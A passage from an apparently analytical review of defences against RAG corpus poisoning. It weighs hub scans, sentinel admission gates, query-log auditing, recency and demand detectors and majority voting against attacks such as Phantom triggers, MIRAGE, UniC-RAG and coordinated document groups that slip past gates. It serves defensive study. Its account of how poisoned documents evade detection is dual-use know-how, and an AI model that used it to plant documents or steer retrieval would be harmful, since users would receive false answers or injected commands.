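A fixed score threshold might reduce this work. Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs, and every passage scored below 10, whereas their planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17. An operator who investigated only scores above 10 would therefore have had nothing to review. But the planted hubs were scored in collections of about 5,000 items, and nobody has shown that a hub would score as highly among a million. The scores may not be comparable, because 10,000 queries returning 20 results each can reach at most 200,000 of the million passages. Most passages then have no hits, so the median and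 the MAD are both zero, and the formula needs some minimum value in place of the MAD.

Broad text attacks should nevertheless be easy to find by counting how often each passage is retrieved. GASLITE's 100 general passages together reached 5% to 20% of unseen queries on most retrievers. In a scan of 10,000 similar queries, they would average at least 5 to 20 hits each, while an average passage in MS MARCO would get about 0.01. A MIRAGE document is much harder to find this way because it is retrieved for questions about its own subject, just as the genuine version is.

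The counts depend on the queries used in the scan. If users ask short questions and the scan uses whole documents instead, it may look for hubs in the wrong part of the embedding space. Zhang and colleagues found that attackers face the same problem, since an image built from the wrong kind of caption was retrieved for far fewer queries. Very large attacks can also distort the baseline. The scanner separated hubs from ordinary items perfectly when hubs made up at most 2% of a collection, but much less well on collections of code and medical abstracts when hubs made up 20% or more.

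### Hubs within one topic

An attacker may care about only one topic, such as medical advice. Suppose a document comes up for 40% of the queries on a topic that accounts for 1% of traffic, and for no others. Its exposure is

$$0.40 \times 0.01 = 0.004 = 0.4\%$$

In an index of 5,000 documents with 20 results per query, the average hit rate is also 20/5,000, or 0.4%, so the document looks ordinary in a scan of all queries. If the defender scans only queries on the topic, the document's hit rate is 40%, a hundred times the average for the index.

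Legitimate documents on the topic will also have high hit rates in that scan. If the index has 500 of them and they fill the results, they average 4%, so the planted document still stands out. If there are only 50, they also average 40%, and the planted document no longer stands out. Scanning by topic is most useful for subjects with many documents but few queries.

In a larger index, a scan of all queries may be enough. With a million documents and 20 results per query, the average document appears for 0.002% of queries, so one that appears for 0.4% is at 200 times the average. But harmless documents can crowd poisoned ones out of the alerts a reviewer sees. Habler and colleagues put ten topic hubs in a collection with 15 harmless hubs that came up for all kinds of queries, and allowed ten alerts. All ten alerts were for harmless hubs. When the scan used only queries on the target topic,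 it found every topic hub.

That test assumes the defender knows which topic to scan. An operator who divided a corpus into 500 topics and reviewed ten from each would have to read 5,000 documents.

### Why a scan misses a trigger

A trigger-based document can have no hits even if the scan covers every topic. If $\pi$ is the share of scan queries that contain the trigger, $r_1$ the document's retrieval rate with the trigger, and $r_0$ its rate without it, the scan will measure

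$$h_d = \pi r_1 + (1 - \pi)\, r_0$$

Phantom and BadRAG are designed to push $r_0$ towards zero. If no scan query contains the trigger, $\pi$ is also zero, and the document looks like one that nobody ever needs. Even a common trigger may produce few hits. The Phantom document for "netflix" entered the top five for 97% of queries with that word, but if one scan query in 10,000 mentions Netflix, a scan of 10,000 queries would produce only about one hit on average.

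A defender could raise $\pi$ by adding likely triggers to unrelated queries. Testing 1,000 names and brands with 50 queries each would take 50,000 searches, which a computer can run easily. A Phantom document would appear in the results for most of the 50 queries containing its trigger and disappear when the trigger was removed. Legitimate articles about Netflix might show the same pattern, so someone would still have to read the results. This method wouldn't work against AgentPoison's optimised phrases, because there are far too many possible phrases to test.

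A defender can check a document's text and its neighbouring documents without knowing the trigger. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a perplexity filter removed every Phantom document, and CleanBase found most of them when the attacker planted several. A single, fluently written document with a rare trigger would be much harder to find by any of these methods.

### Comparing new documents with trusted ones

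Instead of running queries, a defender can check whether a new document's embedding resembles those of trusted documents. Xian and colleagues do this for a chosen set of queries, such as common medical questions. The defender first collects clean documents that answer those queries and calculates their mean embedding $\mu$ and their covariance $S$, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A new document with embedding $x$ gets the score

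$$s(x) = (x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma_\beta^{-1}\, (x - \mu), \qquad \Sigma_\beta = (1-\beta)\,S + \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\, I$$

This is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the clean documents vary little. If their standard deviation is 0.1 in one direction and 0.3 in another, a shift of 0.3 adds 9 to the score in the first direction but 1 in the second. The $\beta$ term pulls the estimated variation towards being equal in every direction, because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and a small set of documents gives an unreliable estimate of the variation in each.

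The detection method works because a planted document containing a copy of the question is much closer to that question than genuine answers are, and in a direction where few clean documents lie. Xian and colleagues report nearly perfect detection of their own attack in almost every combination of corpus, retriever and question set, and they caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's documents.

Xian and colleagues set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the clean documents' scores, so about 5% of similar clean documents would fail the check. A legitimate FAQ page might be especially likely to fail, since it also begins with a question. The defender also has to choose the queries in advance, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They didn't test text like MIRAGE's, which starts from a genuine document and probably stays closer to the trusted ones.

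A simpler check measures only the length of each document's vector, which can reveal attacks that exploit the dot product. It worked for Xian and colleagues on Contriever, where longer texts have longer vectors. But Kim and colleagues found that with DPR it removed only about 2% of PoisonedRAG's documents on Natural Questions.

### Checking documents on arrival

A periodic scan leaves a hub active until the next scan. An admission gate instead tests each document before users can retrieve it. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, built one that uses a fixed set of $M$ test queries, called sentinels. For each sentinel $q_j$, the gate stores $\tau_j$, the similarity score of the document currently in k-th place. A new document would enter the top-k if it scored higher, so its expected exposure is

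$$h(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[E(d) \cdot E(q_j) > \tau_j\big]$$

The gate quarantines the document if $h(d)$ exceeds a cut-off. Pathak and Sharma used 5,571 sentinels and a corpus of 100,000 documents on finance, health and science, and considered the top ten results for each sentinel. They chose a cut-off of 0.07%, which about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed. A document could therefore enter the results for only about four sentinels without being quarantined. The topic document in the earlier example, with an exposure of 0.4%, would be well over the cut-off.

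In principle, separate cut-offs for each topic might catch hubs that a single global cut-off misses. To test this, Pathak and Sharma optimised vectors to match one topic while penalising matches with other topics, and steadily increased the penalty.

| Penalty | Queries reached on the topic | Queries reached overall | Caught by one global cut-off | Caught by topic cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
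| 0 | 93% | 21.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 6.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 7% | 0.0% | 35.5% | 34.2% |

The topic cut-offs never did better. A hub that was not retrieved for other topics also lost most of its reach within its own. Pathak and Sharma attribute this to embeddings occupying a narrow cone, so that moving a document towards one topic's queries also moves it towards queries in general. The document in the example, which reaches 40% of one topic's queries and no others, may therefore be hard to build.

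The global gate also caught all 24 hubs aimed at unrelated queries. When the attacker had to produce actual text for a topic hub, the gate caught 91% on average over five runs, compared with 85% for topic cut-offs. Results for topic hubs depended on the embedding model, and the global gate caught only 58% of them on E5.

This is consistent with the Cisco test, in which scanning by topic was essential. In that test, harmless hubs used up a fixed number of alerts, whereas a gate judges each document separately and can quarantine all the hubs. Pathak and Sharma also found an exception to their result, an effective topic hub that got past both kinds of gate in an isolated, tightly focused COVID-19 collection with only 50 queries.

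The biggest practical problem is legitimate documents that behave like hubs. The gate flagged only about 1% of general overviews and randomly chosen documents, but 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents that came up most often in the corpus. Users would miss these documents most. Pathak and Sharma suggest checking where such documents came from, but an operator who relied on the source alone would have to trust at least 99% of legitimate sources in advance to match the gate's error rate.

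The gate adds only about 3% to the time needed to process a new document. But it tests only the queries the defender has collected, and it isn't designed for poison aimed at a single question. A MIRAGE document about one fact would probably pass, since it should enter the results for about as many sentinels as the genuine document it imitates.

Slower checks force a choice between safety and making new documents available quickly. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of handling new documents when the checking system has a backlog. Holding every document until its check finished let no poisoned documents through in a simulation with a perfect checker, but legitimate documents took 6.3 seconds to appear. Showing documents immediately led to a median of 34 poisoned retrievals before the checks caught up. Showing them immediately but later hiding any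 that hadn't passed by a deadline cut the median to 7, although legitimate documents also disappeared, typically for about five seconds. A company's internal wiki could easily tolerate a six-second delay, but a quarantine that waits for a human reviewer could last much longer.

Xu and colleagues then replaced the perfect checker with a real one, which looked for repetition within a document and for an unusual distance from its nearest neighbours. They had tuned it on poison that repeats the target question. It caught 125 of 128 new poisoned documents made the same way, but only 4 of 64 made by a different method with more natural text, and it rejected 65 of 320 clean documents. When they ran the whole system with this checker, every poisoned document that passed was still retrievable at the end of the test, because the deadline applied only to documents still waiting for a decision.

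## What does monitoring live queries reveal?

A scan covers only the queries a defender thinks to try. Live traffic also includes queries the defender didn't anticipate, so it may turn up a document that no scan retrieved. An operator can read a random sample of queries, count how often the system retrieves each document, or look for new documents it rarely retrieves.

### How many queries an auditor has to check

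Suppose an auditor picks $n$ queries at random and reads the documents and answer for each. If a trigger appears in a share $\pi$ of all queries, the probability that the sample contains no example of it is

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-\pi)^n$$

If a trigger appears in one of every 1,000 queries, an auditor who samples 500 queries has a $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%, chance of missing it entirely. A hub with an exposure of 20% would come up about 100 times in the same sample, and almost never fewer than 70. To have a 95% chance of seeing a trigger at least once, the auditor needs about $3/\pi$ queries, where $\pi$ is the fraction of queries that contain the trigger.

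| How often the trigger appears | Chance that 500 queries miss it | Queries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 300,000 |

Reading 3,000 queries at two minutes each would take 100 hours. The auditor also has to notice the poison, and a fluent false claim may look like any other answer. If an auditor needs five examples to see a pattern, a trigger that appears once in 1,000 queries requires a sample of about 9,200. It therefore makes sense to have a computer count retrievals over the whole log and have people read only the documents that stand out.

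The log has to go back far enough to include rare triggers, though. A service that handles 1,000 queries a day collects 30,000 in a month, which gives a 95% chance of recording at least one example of a trigger that appears in 1 in 10,000 queries. For a trigger that appears in 1 in 100,000, even 180 days of logs would have a 17% chance of containing no example. Old logs are also useful after someone finds a poisoned document, because they show which earlier queries retrieved it and therefore which answers may need correcting.

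These calculations assume that queries arrive independently, which real ones don't. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPulse*, published records of 7,106 requests from one week of a university's question-answering service. Requests that arrived close together tended to retrieve the same documents. A trigger such as a politician's name might similarly appear hundreds of times in one week and never in the next, so a sample spread over several months is safer than one of the same size from a single day.

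A random sample of live queries also contains many duplicates. *Capacity Planning for Vertical Search Engines* (2010) found that 1% of the distinct queries made up 41% of requests in one search engine's log and 59% in another's. In the second log, about 295 of 500 randomly chosen requests would come from that 1%. An auditor could skip the duplicates, or sample by document and check one query for each recently added document that the system has retrieved. Sampling by document would cover even a trigger-based document that the system had retrieved only once.

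### Comparing sensitive and benign queries

*Semantic Chameleon*, which tested detectors on Wikipedia articles and on posts from a security forum, proposes a measure called the query pattern differential. The defender collects sensitive queries, which an attacker might have a reason to target, and benign ones. If the retriever returns document $d$ for a share $s_d$ of the sensitive queries and a share $b_d$ of the benign ones, then

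$$\text{QPD}(d) = \frac{s_d}{s_d + b_d}$$

A document that comes up for 90% of sensitive queries and 0.1% of benign ones scores 0.9/0.901, or about 0.999. A hub that comes up for 30% of each scores 0.5.

Both quantities have to be rates, because counts depend on the size of each query set. The example code in Thornton's *Corpus-Dependent RAG Poisoning* (2025) uses 20 sensitive queries and 100 benign ones, so a document returned for all of them would score 0.17 with counts and 0.5 with rates. A hundred benign queries are also too few to measure a rate of 0.1%, since the smallest rate above zero would be 1%.

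The next table compares the differential with exposure, which hub scanners measure. It uses invented rates and assumes that sensitive queries make up 0.1% of traffic.

| Document | Sensitive queries | Benign queries | Differential | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison aimed at sensitive queries | 90% | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.19% |
| Universal hub | 30% | 30% | 0.5 | 30% |
| Honest specialist document | 60% | 0.05% | 0.999 | 0.11% |
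| Poison aimed at a subject the defender considers benign | 0% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |

A hub scanner would find the universal hub but probably not the poison aimed at sensitive queries, while the differential would find that poison but not the hub. Neither finds the document in the last row, which could easily be a Phantom document whose trigger is a film company's name.

Using both measures restricts the attacker. To come up for 90% of sensitive queries and keep the differential at or below 0.9, a document would also have to come up for at least 10% of benign queries, which would make it an obvious hub. But a defender can't reject every document with a differential above 0.9, because the legitimate specialist document in the table scores as high as the poisoned one. In a hospital's system, for example, a dosing guide for a dangerous drug should come up for questions about that drug and almost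 nothing else.

This may explain why the measure worked much better on Wikipedia than on the security forum. *Semantic Chameleon* planted pairs of documents in nine attacks on each corpus and compared four detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are poisoned with the share of poisoned documents that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Wikipedia articles (FEVER) | Security forum |
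|---|---|---|
| Query pattern differential | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Unusual keywords | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the average embedding | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents that keep appearing together | 0.182 | 0.003 |

The differential did best on both, but 0.171 is a poor score. The author's description of *Semantic Chameleon* also says the scores came from "optimistic thresholding". At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the differential caught 66.7% of the poison on Wikipedia and 16.7% on the forum.

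*Semantic Chameleon* translates that rate into 9.7 and 6.8 alerts a day. These numbers are 0.01% of the documents in each corpus, so they count the false alarms from one scan, regardless of how many queries users send. If the forum contained a single poisoned pair, a scan would flag an average of 0.3 poisoned documents and 6.8 clean ones, so about one alert in twenty would point to a poisoned document.

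The Wikipedia result is also odd, because the attack there wasn't discreet. The planted documents came up for 50% to 70% of benign queries that contained security-related words. A document that came up for every sensitive query and 60% of benign ones would score only 0.63. The detector could presumably still pick out the planted documents because few Wikipedia articles come up for questions about hacking.

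The paper also suggests watching for documents that no query retrieves for a long time and that then suddenly become popular. The idea is untested, since a test would require months of real traffic. The bursts that Wang and colleagues found suggest that many legitimate documents, such as a university's exam rules just before exams, would set off this alarm.

### Ordinary documents that together fill a result list

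Some attacks are hard to detect with either measure because no single document looks unusual. Pathak and Sharma showed that an admission gate based on exposure stops most hubs. In a second paper, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), they attack their own gate with groups of documents that each have low exposure but together take over the results for one query.

The attacker knows the target query, the embedding model and the gate's sentinel queries. Pathak and Sharma first tried one document with the same embedding as the target. The gate admitted it for 50.6% of 10,200 queries. It passed more often when the target had few other queries near it in the embedding space (60.9%) than when the target was near the centre (38.4%). For most of the remaining queries, shifting the document's embedding slightly away from the centre was enough to get it admitted, and the document typically kept a cosine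 similarity of 0.986 with the target.

The attacker then places several documents close to the target. Each has a similarity of about 0.98, while the tenth-best legitimate document scores only about 0.68, so all the planted documents reached the top ten, whether there were three, five or ten of them. The attack worked nearly as well on the kind of approximate index that commercial systems use, where ten planted documents took 9.9 of the top ten places on average.

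To test whether this would change answers, Pathak and Sharma wrote ten documents for each target in ordinary language, each containing the query's words and giving a meaningless code as the correct answer. All ten passed the gate, and the generator, Qwen2.5-7B, repeated the code for 88% of the targets, compared with none when the planted documents were absent. The attack closely resembles PoisonedRAG's black-box attack but uses ten documents instead of five. The new finding is that an exposure gate offers almost no protection against it.

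A defender could instead check each group of new documents together. Pathak and Sharma's first group check tested for documents unusually similar to one another, and it caught every tightly packed group. But documents spread further apart got past it while staying close enough to the target to fill its results. A second check counted how many sentinels the documents had in common. With both checks, the attacker's documents still took up 4.5 of the ten results on average.

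Stricter thresholds still left the attacker 4.5 places at every false-positive rate up to 10%, and they stopped the attack only when the check also flagged every honest upload. On a second corpus, which contained general web pages, the attacker kept 7.8 places. In tests on five embedding models with newly calibrated checks, the attacker kept between 7.6 and 9.3. The model from the main test went from 4.5 to 8.8 in these tests, so the number depends heavily on how the defender sets up the checks.

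### The proof and its assumptions

Pathak and Sharma argue that no better check of this kind exists. Let $A$ be the distribution of groups that the attacker uploads and $B$ the distribution of honest groups of the same size. A check sees only the embeddings of the new documents and the sentinels. Whatever rule it uses,

$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} \;\le\; \text{TV}(A, B)$$

Recall is the share of attacks the check catches. $\text{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $A$ and $B$ give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance is 0.05, a check with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 6% of attacks.

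This inequality holds for any two distributions, so the argument depends on whether malicious and honest uploads are that similar. To test this, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of groups, using every feature such a check could calculate. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen honest group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

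The classifier separated attacks from real groups of documents perfectly (AUC 1.00), even when those groups covered niche topics with few queries nearby. It failed (AUC 0.46) only against honest uploads made by moving the embeddings of real documents on one topic to the kind of location where the attacker's documents have to be. With the false-positive rate set at 1% over a mixture of honest uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the moved groups.

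No real documents had those moved embeddings, so the result depends on whether honest people sometimes upload documents with embeddings like them. This is plausible when a company starts adding files about a new line of business that its sentinels don't cover. But the real niche topics in the experiment were easy to tell apart from attacks, which suggests that such uploads may be uncommon.

How uncommon they are makes an enormous difference. Suppose they make up a share $p$ of honest uploads, and the classifier can't distinguish them from attacks but recognises everything else. It can then use its whole false-positive allowance $\alpha$ on them, and its recall is

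$$\text{recall} = \min\left(1, \frac{\alpha}{p}\right)$$

With $\alpha$ at 1%, the classifier would catch 4% of attacks if $p$ is 25%, 20% if $p$ is 5%, and all of them if $p$ is 1% or less. The two rates Pathak and Sharma report imply that the moved groups made up about a quarter of their honest uploads. An operator who rarely receives such uploads could quarantine them all for a person to check, and the 4.2% figure wouldn't apply.

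The paper also treats the classifier's failure as evidence that the distance between the distributions is close to zero. But the failure shows only that this classifier couldn't find a difference. A better classifier might find one, which would prove that the distributions differ.

Finally, the inequality covers only checks based on embeddings and sentinels. The abstract's claim that "no admission-time defense stops" the attack is therefore broader than the proof. A check of the text could flag ten new documents that all repeat one question and give the same strange answer, and a check of sources could flag that they came from one new account. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover source checks. They tested a perplexity filter, which flagged none of the fluent documents, but perplexity measures only how natural a text sounds.

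The 88% success rate and the 4.2% detection rate also come from different versions of the attack. The fluent documents that changed the answers were tested against the single-document gate and the perplexity filter. The more widely spread groups that got past the group checks were vectors, not text. When the researchers used a gradient search to turn planted vectors into text, it produced gibberish that the perplexity filter always caught. They don't report any fluent text that both passes every check and changes the answer.

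### Using recency and demand

Checks at admission cannot show whether anyone wants the new documents, so Pathak and Sharma built a detector that runs after retrieval and combines two measurements. Recency is the share of a query's top ten results that entered the corpus within a recent period. Demand is the number of different queries that retrieve the same group of new documents. Legitimate new documents on a topic should be retrieved for various questions about it, while the attacker's group should be retrieved for little besides its target. The detector flags a result list if it consists mainly of new documents that hardly any other queries retrieve as a group.

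The test used groups of planted documents for 300 target queries, plus 300 honest uploads. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, the detector caught every attack, while the best admission check caught 4.2%. The detector flagged none of the 714 benign queries that had retrieved new honest documents.

This result is more informative than many because it includes the false-positive rate. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate for the threshold the defender would use. For a service where 100 queries a day retrieve mostly new documents, a rate of 1% would mean about one false alarm a day, which a person could easily investigate.

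The 100% and 4.2% figures are less comparable than they look, because the admission check evaluates a group of uploads and the demand detector evaluates a query's results. The admission check failed on honest uploads in places with few queries. If a user did ask about one of those places, demand would be low and the documents new, just as with the attacker's documents. The hardest case for the admission check should therefore also be hard for the demand detector.

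Seeing the query alone doesn't seem to be enough to detect poisoning reliably. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) looked for groups of retrieved passages that were similar both to the query and to one another, without using any history of other queries. Across seven embedding models, their score distinguished poisoned results from honest ones with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.74, because honest passages about the same event also resemble each other. The demand detector's advantage may therefore come from its record of other queries and of when documents arrived.

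The detector also works only on groups of documents. A MIRAGE or Phantom document takes one place in the top ten, so if the other nine documents are old, the recency measurement is only 10%. A universal hub has the opposite of the pattern the detector flags, because it comes up for far too many different queries.

### How realistic is the simulated demand?

Pathak and Sharma took their queries from four public research collections on finance, health and science. Such collections contain few different wordings of the same question, so a group aimed at one query is unlikely to appear for another. On a real service, hundreds of people might ask who won an election, each in their own words. A group planted for that question would appear for many of those queries, and to the detector it would look like a popular new article.

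Xu and colleagues found some evidence of this overlap when they studied what happens while new documents wait for checks. Poison built for one set of queries also came up for 12% to 38% of other queries on the same topic, but for none of 40 queries on unrelated topics. A narrow range of queries, rather than a single query, may therefore retrieve a planted group.

The detector probably works best on attacks that affect few people. Pathak and Sharma note that the signal weakens when the target question is popular. It also weakens if the attacker waits until the documents are no longer new, or sends queries to create fake demand. An operator could partly deal with fake demand by counting different users instead of different queries, but this requires a log that identifies users.

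Legitimate documents can also be retrieved very rarely. In the university service, a few documents were retrieved constantly and the great majority much less often. *ContextPilot* (2025) found a similar pattern in three question-answering datasets, where the most popular 20% of documents accounted for 50% to 79% of retrievals. *VectorLiteRAG* (2025) measured groups of similar documents and found that the most popular 20% of groups received nearly 60% of searches on a Wikipedia collection and over 93% on ORCAS, a set of real search-engine queries.

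Suppose a company's assistant handles 1,000 queries a day, and one in 10,000 is about a rarely used type of leave. When the company uploads a new policy on that leave, the assistant will receive an average of 0.7 questions about it in the first week. If anyone asks that week, there is a 69% chance that only one person will. If the policy fills most of the results, that person's query will look much like the target of an attack.

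Pathak and Sharma's test included few cases this sparse, or perhaps none that the detector got wrong by chance. If each query retrieved only one upload, the 714 benign queries amount to about 2.4 per honest upload, so an attack may have differed from an honest upload by as little as one query versus two or three. With so little data per upload, an operator would want to know how the detector performs on months of real traffic before letting it block anything automatically.

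### What the logs reveal about users

People ask assistants about illnesses, pay disputes and colleagues, so a query log that helps detect poisoning also records private matters. But some of the measures in this section need less detail than others.

| Task | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|
| Measuring exposure | Which documents each query retrieved |
| Calculating the query pattern differential | The same, plus a label marking each query as sensitive or benign |
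| Measuring recency and demand | Retrieved documents, the dates they arrived, and a way to tell queries apart |
| Identifying an unknown trigger | The text of the queries |

In their dataset, Wang and colleagues replaced every question and document with a number, but kept the times, the conversation each request belonged to, and the list of retrieved documents. These records are enough to calculate each document's exposure without the text. They are less useful for measuring demand, because nobody can tell from the numbers whether two differently worded questions mean the same thing.

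Removing the text also protects users less inside an organisation than outside it. An administrator can look up document 6123, see that it is the policy on cancer treatment leave, and know roughly what the employee asked. An operator could reduce this risk by deleting the individual records and keeping only daily totals for each document. Those totals would be enough to find hubs, but nobody could later work out whose answers a poisoned document had affected.

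According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit records include the user, the time and the files that Copilot used, but identify each prompt by a number instead of quoting it. Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days by default. The text of a prompt may still be stored elsewhere, because organisations can choose to retain prompts for a set period even after users delete them.

Snowflake's *Monitor Cortex Search requests* describes a search log that customers have to switch on. The log stores the full text of each query with the user's name and role, but the listed fields don't include the documents returned. To measure exposure to poisoned documents, an operator would have to rerun the old queries, and the results could differ if the corpus had since changed.

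Logs can also have gaps. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that users could get Copilot to summarise a file without the file's name appearing in the audit record. Before Microsoft fixed this, a poisoned file could have influenced an answer without appearing in the log. The same article cites a law firm's warning that a court could demand files simply because the records show that Copilot opened them, which gives companies a reason to keep fewer records.

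### Who can see demand

The people who check new documents may not have access to queries. In Snowflake, only a search service's owner, people with a special monitoring permission and the account's administrators can read its query log. According to Microsoft's *Monitor query requests in Azure AI Search*, that service stores the text of queries only if operators add a setting. Microsoft also warns that when an application connects with a shared key, the service can't distinguish between users, so the application has to record who sent each query. From the service's logs alone, operators can't tell whether the queries came from a hundred people or from one attacker creating fake demand.

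Large databases split their documents among several servers, which creates a similar problem for the group checks. Pathak and Sharma found that if each server checks only its own uploads, an attacker can send one document to each so that no server receives a group. The operator needs to examine the uploads to all the servers together, along with the queries that retrieve them.

Several organisations may search the same collection, such as a medical library that a vendor maintains. Suppose ten hospitals each send it 1,000 queries a day, and one query in 100,000 contains a trigger. Each hospital would see the trigger about once every 100 days, while the vendor would see it about once every ten days. But the vendor can monitor the queries together only if it is allowed to keep and combine them, and they may contain details about patients.

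## What can be done once a poisoned document has been retrieved?

A poisoned document in the top-k still has to influence the generator for the attack to succeed. An operator can surround it with other documents, remove it before the generator writes the answer, or combine several answers so that no single document decides the result. If these defenses fail, someone has to find the document afterwards and correct the answers it affected.

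### Retrieving more documents

If the system retrieves more documents, each poisoned one makes up a smaller part of the context. PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question, which can fill a top-five list but only a tenth of a top-50 list. According to Geng and colleagues, the PoisonedRAG paper proposed this defence and found that it considerably weakened the attack.

A small increase in the number of retrieved documents may not be enough to stop an attack. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested HotpotQA questions with three poisoned documents each. Retrieving ten documents instead of five lowered the attack's success rate only from 76% to 74%.

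A longer list also lets in poisoned documents that would have just missed a shorter one. For MIRAGE, the two effects roughly cancelled out when the list grew from five documents to twenty.

Chen and colleagues ran the same test on the other attacks they built from MIRAGE's invented questions, with each attacker planting one document. Multiplying each attack's retrieval rate by its success rate once retrieved gives the number of biomedical trials, out of 1,000, that produced the attacker's answer.

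| Attack | 5 retrieved | 10 retrieved | 20 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, one fact | 593 | 585 | 597 |
| MIRAGE, whole document | 188 | 168 | 191 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 392 | 389 | 401 |
| PARADOX | 252 | 308 | 298 |
| Injected instruction | 232 | 249 | 266 |
| Corpus poisoning | 248 | 228 | 214 |

Chen and colleagues say the older attacks weaken significantly as the context grows, but this is true only of the success rate once the poisoned document has been retrieved. Over all trials, corpus poisoning had about 14% fewer successes with the larger context, while injected instructions had about 15% more.

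Retrieving more documents can make a universal attack more effective. UniC-RAG's 100 texts all carry the same instruction, so a longer list of retrieved texts may contain several that reinforce one another. When Geng and colleagues lengthened the list from five texts to twenty, attack success rose from 82% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 68% to 77% on a large Wikipedia corpus. On HotpotQA, one harmful computer command appeared in 46% of answers with five texts and 63% with twenty. With 30 to 50 texts, the attack that inserts a link was generally more effective still, although its success rate on HotpotQA fell slightly, staying above 95%.

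None of these tests included a trigger-based attack. A Phantom document already ranks in the top five for most queries that contain its trigger, so retrieving more documents would add competing ones without making the poisoned one much more likely to appear. Dilution might therefore work better against Phantom than against UniC-RAG.

### Rewording queries and documents

Another defence has a language model rephrase each query before the search. This should stop some triggers that depend on exact wording, since a rewriting model would probably drop a stray "cf" or correct a grammar mistake. It wouldn't stop a trigger such as "Netflix", because any rewording of a question about Netflix still has to mention the company.

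Broad poison is similarly hard to avoid by rewording queries, because it matches their meaning. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rephrase all 500 target queries before the system retrieved five texts for each. The table shows the UniC-RAG attack's success across all queries.

| Dataset | Original queries | Rephrased queries |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82.2% | 76.4% |
| HotpotQA | 90.8% | 91.0% |
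| MS MARCO | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.4% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the attack withstands rephrasing, but on MS MARCO rephrasing prevented more than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Most of that reduction came from retrieving the poisoned document less often, with the rate falling from 84% to 69%. MIRAGE was less affected, and its success rate over all biomedical trials fell only from 59% to 56%.

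The operator can also rephrase the retrieved documents to try to break up hidden instructions or optimised strings. This lowered MIRAGE's success by only three percentage points, since a faithful paraphrase of a false claim is still false. For corpus poisoning, rephrasing increased the attack's success over all trials from 25% to 30%. The rewriting model presumably turned a partly garbled passage into readable text, which made the false claim more convincing.

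### Answering from each document separately

In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the retrieved documents together, so a single poisoned document can influence how it interprets the rest. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, prevents this by having the model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the keywords that appear in too few, and has the model write a final answer from the rest.

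A simple vote shows why this defense can come with a guarantee. Suppose the system retrieves five documents, each gives one answer, and an answer needs three votes to win. A poisoned document controls only its own vote, whatever its text contains. If no unpoisoned document supports the false answer, the outcome depends on how many of the five documents are poisoned and how many of the others give the correct answer.

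| Poisoned documents among the five | Can the false answer get three votes? | When does the correct answer get three votes? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | If at least three of the five honest documents support it |
| 1 | No | If at least three of the four honest documents support it |
| 2 | No | If all three honest documents support it |
| 3 or more | Yes | Never |

A single MIRAGE or Phantom document can't win this vote, but five PoisonedRAG texts can, as can the groups of planted documents that get past an admission gate.

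But blocking the false answer doesn't ensure a correct one. If a company has only one document about a type of leave, the correct answer can't get more than one vote. Some questions need facts from two documents, neither of which gives the answer alone. HotpotQA consists of such questions, and Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGSentinel* that RobustRAG lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on it from 76% to 55% when there was no attack.

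Jiao and colleagues tested what happens as poisoned documents approach half of the pool. With three poisoned documents in a pool of ten and Llama 2 13B as the generator, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded against the RobustRAG defence for 20% to 33% of questions, depending on the dataset. With five, it succeeded for 62% to 76%. On GPT-4o with three poisoned documents, RobustRAG made almost no difference: the attack succeeded for 24% to 30% of questions with it and 22% to 32% with no defence.

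### Keeping the documents that agree

RAGSentinel also relies on an honest majority, but it removes suspicious documents and then has the generator answer once from the rest. To compare the documents, it uses a separate model, called a surrogate encoder, and measures how each document changes that model's internal state. If $\phi(q)$ is the state after reading the query and $\phi(q, p_i)$ the state after reading the query with document $p_i$, the change is

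$$\delta_i = \phi(q, p_i) - \phi(q)$$

The method ignores dimensions that hardly respond to any document and shrinks unusually large changes. It then subtracts the average change, because the documents are all about the query's subject and will have some effects in common. The remainder should reflect how each document differs from the others, including in what it claims.

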